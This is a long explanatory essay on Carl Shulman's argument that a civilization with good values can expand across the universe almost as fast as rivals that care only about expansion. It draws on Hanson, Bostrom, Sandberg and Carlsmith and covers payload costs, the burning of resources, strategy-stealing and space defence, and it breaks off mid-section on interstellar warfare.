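# Carl Shulman's argument that spreading happiness to the stars costs little more than just spreading

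## The worry that competition in space would leave nothing of value

"Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading" is a short essay about what would happen if civilizations with different values raced one another to settle the universe. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on artificial intelligence, philanthropy and the long-run future, published it on 17 September 2012 on his blog, *Reflective Disequilibrium*. The *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists several papers he wrote with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose ideas form much of the post's background.

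Shulman imagines two advanced civilizations, close neighbours, that begin expanding into an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible, and produce much less welfare or even negative welfare. If the Locusts have a decisive advantage, they take nearly everything, and there is little anyone could do to make the distant future good. If their advantage is slight, the Eudaimonians might still get about half of the universe, which would be a great deal.

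In 2012 there were serious reasons to expect that competition in space would leave nothing of value. They came mainly from Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, and they matter because so much is at stake in space.

### The cosmic endowment

Writers on the long-run future use the term cosmic endowment for all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach, seen as resources for creating value. It is enormous but finite, for a reason that Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains. Space is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating, so that distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. A light signal that leaves Earth today will never arrive at a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light-years away, and neither will any spacecraft. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently see lie within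 that distance, and the share shrinks all the time. (Ord assumes the standard cosmological model here. It has strong support, but he does not regard it as settled, and without accelerating expansion the limit might not hold.)

How much of this a civilization could collect depends on its speed. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that craft launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, and craft launched at 99% of it about 4.1 billion. So a civilization would gain from speed even without a rival. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* estimates that roughly 4 × 10²⁰ stars are within reach.

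The usual proposal for settling space is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the materials where it lands and sends the copies onward. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) traces the idea to John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata and to a 1980 paper by Robert Freitas. Armstrong and Sandberg take Freitas's design, whose self-copying part weighed 500 tons, as an upper limit, and assume 30 grams in their own calculations. Nobody has built such a machine, though *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that large ones are already within human capacities. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) points out that the whole project costs only as much as launching the first craft, and the prize is control of perhaps thousands of superclusters of galaxies. Such a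 large return on one launch would encourage rivals to race for it.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed it holds 10¹³ stars. If a civilization could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. His lower estimate, for readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person, assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star and still gives a loss of more than 10¹³ lives per second.

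Bostrom concludes that humanity should be careful rather than hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically speed up or delay settlement by only years or decades, so whether it happens matters far more than when. Existential risk, in his usage, is the risk of an event that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Cutting that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This holds for moral views that add up welfare across people and do not discount the future much. Someone who cares only about people who exist now, or will exist anyway, would give speed more weight.

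The calculation also assumes that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom thought this a modest assumption, since any civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably also provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might not provide them, particularly if somebody else will take the next star system while the settlers make this one pleasant. Bostrom was more guarded a decade later. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014), also online as *How big is the cosmic endowment*, he raised the count to at least 10⁵⁸ lives, compared the happiness of each to a single teardrop of joy, and added that it was important to make sure the tears really were joyful.

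Most writers now use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion rather than from late expansion, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes. Shulman uses the term this way too. In this sense, a universe full of Locusts is wasted no matter how early they arrive.

### Hanson's race for the frontier

The argument that something like Locusts would win goes back to *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a paper about aliens by the economist Robin Hanson (1998). Hanson wanted to know what a region of space would look like after a wave of colonists had passed through it. Astronomers had mostly answered such questions with their own hunches about advanced societies, some expecting relentless growth and others spiritual maturity. Hanson instead reasoned from selection. Whatever the first colonists want, after enough time those at the very front will be the ones whose behaviour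 keeps them there.

The model treats space as nearly empty, with occasional oases such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony. After some time *s* the colony launches *N* new seeds, each of which flies a distance *x* at speed *v*. Many of them never arrive, because of internal failures or collisions with dust and cosmic rays. Hanson writes *A* for the number of seeds a colony must launch to expect one survivor. Stopping at the new oasis takes a further delay, δ. One generation, from landing to landing, therefore lasts

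*T* = *s* + δ + *x*/*v*,

and in that time the lineage advances by *x*, so its average speed is *x*/*T*. Time spent sitting at an oasis slows a lineage down just as surely as a slow ship does. The expected number of descendants that each colony delivers to the next stop is *G* = *N*/*A*.

Colonists can trade these things against one another. A colony that waits longer can afford more seeds, or tougher ones, but loses time. Seeds that fly farther between stops waste less time on landing and growing, but more of them die on the way. At the leading edge, where every oasis is still free, Hanson shows that the surviving strategy must solve

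maximize *x*/*T*, subject to *G* ≥ 1.

In words, colonists at the front move at the highest average speed that a lineage can sustain without dying out.

The constraint therefore binds, and on average exactly one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to found a new colony, even if the oasis launches a million. Suppose a lineage at the front left two survivors per colony instead. Its colonies could then leave a little earlier with fewer seeds, or send them a little farther and accept heavier losses, without dying out. Any that did so would pull ahead and become the new front. This pressure stops only when no slack remains, at *G* = 1.

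Such losses make toughness extremely valuable. If the risk of destruction per unit of distance is constant, halving it raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of arrival to one in a million. A million of these tougher seeds would then produce as many arrivals, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones. Frontier colonists would sacrifice almost anything else for such an improvement.

Most of the settled universe eventually lies far behind the front, though, so the behaviour of those who fall behind matters more for the final result. Hanson assumes that they keep their ancestors' preferences, so they try to catch up and launch again as soon as they can, rather than "staying behind to build stable long-lasting civilizations". He compares this to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Resources that support rapid growth go into the race, while much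 of the starlight and stellar mass may go unused because projects to exploit them take too long to produce a benefit. Hanson was trying to explain why the sky looks so empty and did not try to measure anyone's welfare, but in his picture almost no resources go toward it.

Hanson states the conditions this requires and says that they are not the only reasonable ones. Colonists' values must vary or mutate so that selection can act on them. Colonies must be autonomous enough to act on those values. The wave must run for many generations before it meets another. Property rights in virgin oases must be unenforceable, so that the first seed to land keeps what it finds. Hanson thought this last condition likely, since it is hard to see how anyone could police craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also ignores differences in how hard oases are to defend against later arrivals,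 and holds technology fixed.

The need for many generations looks like the weakest point. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a longer flight between galaxies requires little more than extra time, so a civilization could aim probes directly at every reachable galaxy instead of hopping from one to the next. Each arriving probe would then do the same for the stars around it, and two or three generations would be enough to claim nearly all of them. Selection would therefore have very few generations in which to act. However, their calculation concerns a single civilization without competitors, so it does not show how rivals in a hurry would behave.

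There is another gap, which Hanson himself called perhaps the most serious. He had not much considered slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who might come along afterwards and use what the first wave left. Such a wave, if it set out from the same place at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach less than half the volume, because volume goes with the cube of distance. The same arithmetic gives a wave at 95% of the speed about 86% of the volume. How much the racers ruin thus depends a good deal on how far behind the others are, and on whether anything worth having remains when they arrive. (Hanson came back to colonists who stay behind in a 2008 chapter.)

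### Bostrom's evolutionary argument

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) raised a similar fear without starting from space travel. He argues that evolution, though it produced minds and culture, may not go on producing good things, and he offers two scenarios in which it does not. In one, people become uploads, minds that run as software, and hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialized modules that do the work better. The result is a rich and complex economy with no conscious beings in it. In the other, the workers stay conscious, but what pays is endless drudgery, and humour, love, games and art disappear because they bring no economic advantage.

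Bostrom calls those who hold on to consciousness and such pursuits "eudaemonic agents", a name close to Shulman's "Eudaimonians". Their rivals maximize only fitness. On his account, people today can be eudaemonic because humanity is in an evolutionary disequilibrium. Human preferences formed under older conditions, and humans reproduce slowly, whereas uploads could double their numbers in days. Room in space would not relieve the pressure for long, because even a civilization expanding in all directions at the speed of light gains new resources only in proportion to the square of time, while a population that copies itself freely grows exponentially.

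This would be a disaster even if the eudaemonic agents kept their numbers but owned a shrinking share of the world. Here Bostrom draws on Hanson's model. Strict property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents already have, but nearly all of the cosmic endowment is still unclaimed, and more efficient competitors will claim it first.

One way to prevent this is to stop purely competitive agents from arising. Error-correcting codes can make copying almost perfectly reliable, but Bostrom doubts that this is enough, because minds also change by learning, growing and joining with others, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure to multiply. Another way is to change what success requires, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic ways of living. A single country or colony cannot do this alone, because it would be at a disadvantage against neighbours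 that did not, and selection would then operate between powers instead of within them.

Bostrom therefore proposes a singleton, a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a widely shared moral code that enforces itself. With no outside competitors, it could sustain policies that are less than maximally productive. It could also keep control of distant colonies by giving every colonizer a basic desire to obey its laws, and by not expanding until it could do so reliably. Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that the grim scenarios won't happen. He also concedes that under a singleton, an oppressive regime could become global and permanent.

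The argument works only if acting on good values continually uses up resources, so that a power that devotes resources to worthwhile lives each year has less to compete with the next. Bostrom mentions in passing that some eudaemonic agents might survive by keeping their inclinations "perpetually suppressed". He counts that as a defeat, which it would be if the suppression really had to last forever.

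Shulman imagines two civilizations in the situation that Bostrom's remedy is meant to prevent. No singleton governs them, the territory between them is unclaimed, and one of them cares only about expanding quickly. Shulman accepts these conditions but questions how much the other civilization, the Eudaimonians, would be handicapped by wanting to create happy lives. In a finite universe the race for territory ends, and the Eudaimonians can wait until then to start creating those lives.

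## Shulman's argument that good values barely slow expansion

In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Shulman argues that the Locusts gain almost no competitive advantage from caring only about expansion. The Eudaimonians can also expand at close to the maximum speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies. During that time, an observer would have trouble telling the two civilizations apart.

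History offers few examples of such patience, which may make the plan sound unrealistic. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, reports an explanation from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who made a similar argument soon after Shulman. Most evolved creatures plan only for the short term. Those that want to help others do so now, while those that want power pursue it and before long are in control. Agents that plan far enough ahead would see that they need power to act on their values later, so the altruists among them would compete as hard as anyone else. If this is right, altruists have tended to lose ground because they used their resources early, and a civilization that can wait does not have that problem.

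### The cost of carrying a goal

Shulman assumes that the fastest way to settle the universe is with von Neumann probes. These would fly near the physical limits and build more probes, fuel and launchers where they land. Each would need an artificial intelligence to run it, star maps and a huge library of technology, which Shulman guesses could take up many exabytes. The payload, meaning the instructions for what to do once colonization is finished, might add only one part in a billion, or a gigabyte for every exabyte of other data.

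Data is also only a small part of a probe. Engines, shielding and manufacturing equipment could outweigh it by orders of magnitude, and take correspondingly longer to build. If they outweigh it a thousandfold, the data might slow travel by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years at close to the speed of light, the Eudaimonians would then arrive less than four days after the Locusts.

Shulman offers these numbers as plausible magnitudes and does not derive them from a probe design. The payload could be smaller still if it told the probes to obey orders sent later instead of describing a good life. The most distant galaxies will eventually be out of reach even for light, so orders for the probes there would have to leave home before then. The probes would also need some way to recognize genuine orders, or they would serve whoever controlled the transmitter.

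Shulman argues that a loss of one part in a trillion is negligible compared with the random variation in the process, such as uneven distances between stars, meteorite impacts and radiation from supernovae. However, good and bad luck on separate hops partly cancel out, while a speed penalty adds up over the whole journey, so over a long enough distance even a trillionth would eventually outweigh the luck.

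### Why the race has to end

Shulman grants that if unclaimed resources extended arbitrarily far in all directions, "any speed penalty would be too much". For two civilizations that started 10 light-years apart, a penalty of a trillionth would hardly matter after 10 billion light-years. After a trillion trillion light-years it would be overwhelming, because the faster probes would have surrounded the slower ones and taken virtually everything beyond them. In the actual universe, the accelerating expansion of space limits the race to galaxies within some billions of light-years, so the penalty has little time to build up.

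A simple calculation shows how small the penalty has to be. It is only an illustration, set in static space, with both civilizations starting at the same moment, flying in straight lines and keeping whatever they reach first. Call the starting distance between them *D* and the speed penalty *e*. The Eudaimonians hold out longest in the direction pointing directly away from the Locusts, where the Locusts have to travel an extra distance *D* to reach any given point. They make up a fraction *e* of every light-year, so they draw level at a distance of about

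*D*/*e*

from the Eudaimonians' home. Beyond that distance the Locusts have enclosed them completely. For neighbours 10 light-years apart, the results are as follows.

| Speed penalty | Distance at which the Locusts complete the enclosure | Eudaimonian share of space within 10 billion light-years |
|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | 10 trillion light-years | 49.96% |
| One ten-billionth | 100 billion light-years | 46% |
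| One billionth | 10 billion light-years | 12.5% |
| 1% | 1,000 light-years | Almost none |

At Shulman's estimate of the penalty, the Eudaimonians lose less than 0.1% of the half they would otherwise have had. At a billionth they lose three quarters of it, and at 1% they lose practically all of it. So for civilizations that start this close together, the argument works only if the penalty is well below a billionth. Shulman's estimate is about a thousand times smaller than a billionth. The tolerable penalty grows in proportion to the starting distance, so civilizations that began 10,000 light-years apart could tolerate one a thousand times larger.

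The calculation also favors the Locusts by assuming that their craft can fly straight past Eudaimonian territory. If craft must stop often at oases, as Hanson assumes in his 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, and the Eudaimonians can hold theirs, the Locusts must go around. With a 1% penalty, the same geometry then moves the enclosure from 1,000 light-years away to roughly 4 million. That is still far too close, but *D*/*e* is the minimum distance at which enclosure can happen, and detours can make the actual distance much greater.

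### Goals that do not mutate

Even if carrying good values adds no weight, they are useless unless they survive the trip. Life on Earth copies itself with significant errors in every generation, and Hanson's original model relied on colonists' values varying so that selection could act on them. Shulman replies that computers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes, which would make substantive mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things.

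He gives no figures for this, but a calculation in the discussion under *AGI and lock-in* gives a rough idea of the extra storage needed. That report, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, is about how long advanced AI could keep an institution's goals fixed. The calculation starts from the error rate of ordinary computer memory, at which a single stored bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. If a computer kept three copies of every bit and reset them once a day to the majority value, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would still pick up around a million errors over that time. With five copies of each bit, the whole petabyte would have a 99.99% chance of surviving intact. Keeping five such sets in different places, to protect against accidents like a dropped drive or a deleted file, brings the total to 25 times the original storage.

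That would take a lot of resources if applied to everything a civilization computes, but not if applied to a few crucial files. If only the payload needed this protection, Shulman's penalty would rise from one trillionth to 25 trillionths, and in the example above the Eudaimonians would lose about 2% of their half. The Locusts would probably need similar protection, since random errors would damage them too. The scheme assumes that somebody supplies power and replaces failing hardware, which a probe crossing the space between galaxies would have to do for itself.

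A small penalty also makes mutation less dangerous. A line of Eudaimonian probes that lost its payload would gain only a trillionth in speed, and would have no more time than the Locusts to use that advantage. Mutants therefore could not take over by being faster, though they could still do harm if there were many of them.

None of this helps against changes that come from thinking, which is why Bostrom doubted in 2004 that reliable copying would be enough. A commenter on *AGI and lock-in* imagines a civilization devoted to hedonium, a hypothetical arrangement of matter that produces as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design is twice as efficient. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilization's AIs share, so they switch to making something that isn't pleasure at all, even though every file is intact. Someone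 in the discussion suggested restricting most AIs to narrow jobs and letting none of them do anything resembling philosophy, but thought this seemed a bad idea. It may be less bad in the middle of a race, because a probe has to think about navigation and engineering but hardly at all about ethics. The Eudaimonians could postpone philosophy along with happiness, but they would eventually have to do it.

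### When there is nothing left to burn for

Shulman gives extravagant examples of what Hanson called burning the cosmic commons. Locusts behind the frontier might take apart solar systems to build many-stage rockets with a one-in-10-trillion chance of catching up with the frontier. They might dismantle clusters of galaxies to make telescopes, and use them to send advice that briefly speeds up the leading probes by a trillionth.

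The Eudaimonians would also burn some resources where doing so makes expansion noticeably faster, because this can increase the total that eventually goes into worthwhile lives. But the benefit of extra speed shrinks as the universe fills up, because a faster probe has fewer colonies left to found. The last oases to be reached have no frontier beyond them, so the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn them. Shulman thinks they could cut back on wasteful speedups well before that point.

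Because volume grows with the cube of distance, about half of the volume to be settled lies in the last fifth of the journey. Much of the settled volume also stops being useful to the frontier long before the expansion ends. Hanson notes that colonists find it harder to influence a fast-moving frontier the farther they fall behind it. Suppose the leading probes travel at 99% of the speed of light and have covered 5 billion of 10 billion light-years. A radio message sent from more than about 50 million light-years behind them cannot catch up before they finish, so about 97% of the volume settled by then can no longer help them. If the frontier moved at half the speed of light, help could arrive from much farther back, and the Eudaimonians would have to keep burning resources for longer.

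Settled regions do not all have to wait for the most distant galaxy, as the summary of the argument suggests. Each can switch to creating happiness once it no longer helps the frontier expand. How much of its resources a region would have to use before then depends on whether using more would greatly speed up expansion, which Shulman does not try to estimate.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson largely agreed in the comments under the post. He wrote that a civilization that controls a large share of the initial frontier can end up with a large share of the unburned resources. It has to be patient enough to compete as aggressively as its rivals at first, and to use oases for its own purposes only when they are too far behind the frontier to make much difference there. He said this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a von Neumann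 probe than to find a human with that much patience.

Hanson also pointed him to the "Staying Behind" section of the 2008 chapter, which revises the bleak picture in Hanson's original 1998 model. The chapter describes colonists a million years from now, when technology has stopped improving and everyone has roughly the same tools. If they all devoted everything to the race, they would leave the same burned-out regions as in the 1998 model. But a lineage can stay at the leading edge for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of resources at oases that have already fallen far behind. Competition selects against this "only weakly", since those oases had almost no chance of affecting the race.

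Small diversions like these would transform the regions behind the frontier. If a few colonists stayed at every oasis, all the oases would soon be well developed. If colonists stayed at only a few oases, they could send out probes to resettle the neighbouring ones, which would take only a little longer. In the chapter, conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes far more resources than the conqueror could gain from it, so the first to settle there can stay indefinitely. The long-run population of a region therefore depends on which lineages led the race through it and how often each left colonists behind.

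This fits Shulman's argument closely and improves on it in one way. Locusts who care only about the frontier would abandon the oases they had used, so Eudaimonians who had stayed nearby could move in, although the best resources would be gone. However, Hanson does not predict that the people who stay behind will have good values. He expects their behaviour to be somewhat arbitrary, because selection hardly affects it and it depends on how colonists happen to encode their habits. The Eudaimonians would have to shape that behaviour deliberately. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants, which he considered very good for a forecast that far ahead.

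The Eudaimonians also have to keep what they claim until they use it. One of Shulman's readers worried that they might have to spend everything on defence. Shulman replied that interstellar distances are very large. A threat of attack might rule out slow plans, such as drawing energy from a system over trillions of years, but the owners could at least use its resources quickly. He was less sure on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, where he said, "I'm not going to say I know the answer." He said that attackers can send only a limited amount of matter across such distances, and that a grain of dust can destroy a craft moving near the speed of light. But a star gives out its energy over billions of years, so an attack that consumed a thousand years of one star's output might still be worthwhile if the attackers could then hold another star for a billion years. Defenders might make their stars worthless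 to attackers by extracting the energy first, perhaps by putting the stars into black holes.

### What to put in the payload

Another reader asked why it should be easy to program a probe to maximize welfare, and wondered whether goals that are good for people have a compact description. The Singularity Institute, a research group, was then trying to work out how to build an AI with such goals. Shulman called the choice of a payload "a separate problem". He wrote that a civilization able to build fast probes should also be able to encode the payload it has chosen. Less capable civilizations might launch slow probes early, but later civilizations could overtake them with faster probes or weapons.

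This is a fair answer to a question about storage space, but a civilization that can write down any goal it likes may still face the harder problems of knowing which goal would produce good lives and whether its machines will interpret that goal as intended. An earlier commenter had pointed out that "people leading rich, happy lives full of interest and reward" are probably more complex to specify than hedonium, less efficient to create, and more exposed to a new round of evolution after the race. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a later paper that examines Christiano's version of the argument, raises the related concern that people with good values may fail to make the future go well even if they have disproportionate influence over it.

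A gigabyte of instructions slows a probe by the same amount whether it specifies happy people, hedonium or something horrible, so the small delay doesn't make good payloads more likely than bad ones. Shulman does give a reason to expect some payload. Launching the first probes takes a huge mobilization of resources, and it is hard to rally anyone around machines that only make more machines. Probes that could also provide defence, scientific information or other things people value would attract more support. But the reader he was replying to thought self-interested investors might instead pay for private digital utopias, with little concern for anyone else who had to live in them.

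If values don't affect how fast a civilization expands, they don't increase its share of the universe either. The Eudaimonians get half the universe in the thought experiment because Shulman gives them an equal start. Tomasik accepts that altruists who plan far ahead could remain competitive, but he expects them to be a minority because many agents with less altruistic goals can also plan ahead. He guesses that the long-run balance between altruists and egoists will roughly resemble the balance among powerful people today.

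## Whether rivals that spend everything on speed would win

The Eudaimonians' instructions may weigh almost nothing, but unlike the Locusts, they also want to keep galaxies in usable condition. If a civilization can gain speed by destroying resources, this difference could matter far more than a gigabyte of instructions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised the problem in a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, and returned to it in ForeCast's interview *Consciousness and Competition*. In his example, a civilization that arrives in a galaxy can burn it, very inefficiently, to reach the next one 1% faster. Locusts would do so at once. For neighbours that start 10 light-years apart, a 1% advantage would be decisive.

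### When copying a rival does not help

Carlsmith presents the burning galaxy as a case where the strategy-stealing assumption, which Paul Christiano set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), might fail. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one with goals that people do not share) could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much.

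Christiano imagines a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. Humans might hope to end up with at least 99% of the universe, by an argument he credits to Jessica Taylor. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should get as much as the AI does. Shulman's Eudaimonians follow the same reasoning when they copy everything the Locusts do until the race ends.

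Taylor's argument is about unit-sum games, in which the players divide a fixed total. In a race that destroys resources, the total depends on how the players behave. A civilization that copies the Locusts should still win as much territory as they do, but by then the territory may be worth very little to it. In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai drew a related distinction between gaining a similar amount of influence and getting a good outcome from it.

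Burning resources is wasteful for most other rivals too. Carlsmith compares the Locusts with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn matter into paperclips. Burning a galaxy would leave it with less matter for paperclips, so it and the Eudaimonians would both gain from an agreement to go slower. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced civilizations could make such agreements. But a Locust that values the burning itself has nothing to gain from stopping. The Eudaimonians could try offering it something to stop, perhaps territory, but Carlsmith says on ForeCast that those who want to keep the resources are in the worst bargaining position. He lists other ways the assumption could fail, such as values that forbid some means of expansion, but he worries most about the Locusts.

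A toy model from an online debate about strategy-stealing makes the problem more exact. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning part of what they own. If one burns *a* and the other burns *b*, the first ends up with

(½ − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

galaxies. Each player does best by burning a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of its holdings. They split the second galaxy evenly and finish with three quarters of a galaxy each, when they could have had a whole one each by agreeing not to burn anything.

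As an illustration only, one player can be replaced with a Locust, which does not care what it keeps and so burns its entire half of the first galaxy. The Eudaimonian's best reply is to burn about a fifth of a galaxy, which wins it only 29% of the second galaxy and leaves it with 0.59 galaxies in total. If the prize is instead two galaxies or more, the Eudaimonian does best by burning everything too, and wins half the prize. So copying the Locusts works well early in the race, when there are billions of galaxies still to win, and starts to fail near the end, when a civilization already owns a lot compared with what remains.

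The model takes for granted that burning more always wins more. Whether that is true depends on the physics of fast travel.

### How much speed extra fuel can buy

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated what it would take to settle the universe as fast as possible. He considers a civilization with mature technology that can turn any matter into energy. Suppose it has resources of mass *R*, makes a fraction *f* of them into probes and uses the rest to launch them. The energy available is (1 − *f*)*Rc*². Launching probes with a total mass of *fR* takes

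(γ − 1)*fRc*²,

where γ, the Lorentz factor, is 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as its speed approaches the speed of light, *c*. Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/*f*. Speed is related to γ by *v* = *c*√(1 − 1/γ²), so

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²).

Extra fuel therefore brings quickly diminishing returns. A civilization that burns half of its launch mass reaches 87% of the speed of light. Burning 90% gets it to 99.5%, and burning 99% gets it to 99.995%. If its probes already fly at 99% of the speed of light, burning more fuel can increase their speed by at most about 1%.

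That does not make the Eudaimonians safe, because neighbours 10 light-years apart can't tolerate a speed disadvantage of even a billionth. No rival can go faster than light, so the Eudaimonians could avoid such a disadvantage by flying within a billionth of the speed of light. This takes a γ of about 22,000, which requires resources of about 22,000 times the probe's mass.

Sandberg shows that even sending probes at extreme speeds takes few resources on a cosmic scale. The resources within a given distance grow with the cube of that distance, so the radius a civilization has to harvest grows only with the cube root of the energy per probe. His extreme case is a γ of 100 million, at which the faint radiation left over from the early universe would start producing particles as it hit the probe. The required radius is only 464 times what the same probes would need at a γ of 2, and the solar system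 alone has enough resources. Over 10 billion light-years, such a probe would arrive about 16 seconds after a beam of light.

The figure of 464 is for a probe of fixed mass, but a probe that brakes with a rocket has to carry fuel. Sandberg calculates that even with a perfect rocket, the probe must start with 3.7 times the mass of its payload at a γ of 2, and about 20 times at a γ of 10. Above that, the mass grows roughly in proportion to γ. With this included, the radius grows about 175,000-fold, though this increase matters less because the starting amount is so small. Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending 40 probes to each of the 4.1 billion galaxies within reach at 99% of the speed of light. If each probe carried a 30-gram payload and a perfect rocket, building and launching the fleet at a γ of 100 million would take the mass of about 17 Earths.

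Real probes would probably run into other limits well before that, including dust. Sandberg assumes that a probe survives hitting a grain only if the impact carries less energy than the energy binding the probe together, which for diamond is about 66 million joules per kilogram. He takes a grain of 2.5 micrograms as a plausible hazard. A 30-gram probe could survive hitting one only at speeds up to about 13% of the speed of light, while a one-ton probe could survive at 99.999%. Typical interstellar grains are around a million times lighter and would hardly matter, but nobody knows exactly how many heavier ones there are.

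The thin gas between the stars heats a fast probe by striking it as a beam of protons. At 94% of the speed of light, each square metre of the probe's front receives about 150 kilowatts. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at 99.7% of the speed of light, while a long cylinder with a front of only one square centimetre could fly at 99.995%. These limits are looser between galaxies, where there is less dust and gas, and would not apply to a material much tougher than ordinary molecular matter.

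If the Eudaimonians and the Locusts both reach the same speed limit, burning more resources makes neither faster. The limit is not completely rigid, because a richer civilization can build heavier probes with thicker shields. Sandberg's calculations therefore make a 1% advantage look implausible but don't rule out an advantage of one billionth. They help the Eudaimonians more by showing that a civilization can match whatever the Locusts do with few resources. A single solar system has enough mass to send more than 5,000 tons of probes to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe, at about 96% of the speed of light.

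A group that gathers resources first can reach a distant target sooner than one that sets off immediately. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources leaves at once for a target 200 light-years away and arrives in 240 years. Its poorer rival would take 361 years by the same method, but can arrive in 214 years if it first spends time gathering resources from nearby stars.

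Sandberg concludes that large-scale space settlement need not waste significant resources, but he gives exceptions. A civilization whose probes already fly as fast as possible can still improve its odds by sending more of them, in case one gets lucky or the other side's probes fail on the way. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets, and sending them could use up any amount of resources. The toy model applies again here, since each extra probe slightly increases the expected gain. In the debate over that model, its defender made a similar point about sending extra colony ships and armed escorts instead of faster ships.

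Sandberg's other exception is that colonies might leave home with no ground rules, or bad ones. Distant colonies eventually lose contact, and after that nobody can enforce an agreement between them, so conflict could push them into using up resources early. He cites an estimate that this could reduce the resources' value by a factor of 10³⁰, because computation takes less energy as the universe ages and cools. By that estimate, Shulman's fallback for owners under threat, which is to use a system's resources quickly, could give up nearly all of their potential value.

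### How far each probe flies

How much the racers burn also depends on how often they stop. In Hanson's 1998 model, colonists make many short hops and every stop supplies the next launch. A simple illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose that colonists burn everything at every stop except the last, because the final generation has nowhere left to go. Suppose also that matter is spread evenly and each hop covers a fraction *h* of the final radius. The last generation then occupies only the outer shell, and the share of resources that survives is

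1 − (1 − *h*)³.

| Length of each hop, as a share of the final radius | Share of resources that survives |
|---|---|
| One half | 87.5% |
| One tenth | 27% |
| One fiftieth | 6% |
| One hundredth | 3% |
| One billionth (10 light-years out of 10 billion) | 3 billionths |

If colonists hop from star to star, almost nothing survives. The direct flights in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan avoid this, because other galaxies do not have to supply the fuel. They propose taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the sun, which they calculate would take about 31 years. Launching fusion-rocket probes with 30-gram payloads to 762 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light would then take six hours of the sun's output. With 500-ton payloads, it would take 11,400 years of output, still a short time compared with the journey.

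A probe can sometimes get farther by making stops, however, because a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it as space expands. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light could get 86% farther if it stopped every billion years to accelerate again. At 80% of the speed of light the gain is 60%, and for probes very close to the speed of light it is smaller. He suggests that stops about 330 million light-years apart might be reasonable, roughly a fiftieth of the greatest distance anyone could reach.

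If colonists burned everything around each of those stops, only about 6% of resources would be left. But they would need to relaunch only one probe from each stop, plus some spares to cover losses, which would take a tiny part of a galaxy. The pessimistic numbers in the table apply only if hops are short and colonists have a strong reason to burn everything at each stop. They might have such a reason if direct flights stopped being competitive beyond a few nearby galaxies and colonists could turn stars into energy quickly, perhaps with small black holes. Colonies in the middle would then keep finding new targets to race for.

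### Holding on to territory

Shulman was unsure how well the owners of a star or galaxy could defend it. Space is defence-dominant if whoever reaches resources first can defend them with few resources. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought space was about 80% likely to be defence-dominant, and guessed that doing nothing to stop Locusts would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Like Shulman, this reader pointed to the difficulty of attacking across interstellar distances, and expected a small share of a system's resources to be enough to protect it. Carlsmith said in the talk that people often tell him they are confident that space is defence-dominant, and that their confidence surprises him.

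Beren Millidge makes a more detailed case in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years apart, each with a civilization that controls all its galaxy's energy. The attackers could fire enormous lasers, whose beams would arrive without warning. But they would see their target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beams would take another 2.5 million years to reach it. They could hit stars, which move predictably, but would almost certainly miss anything that kept changing course.

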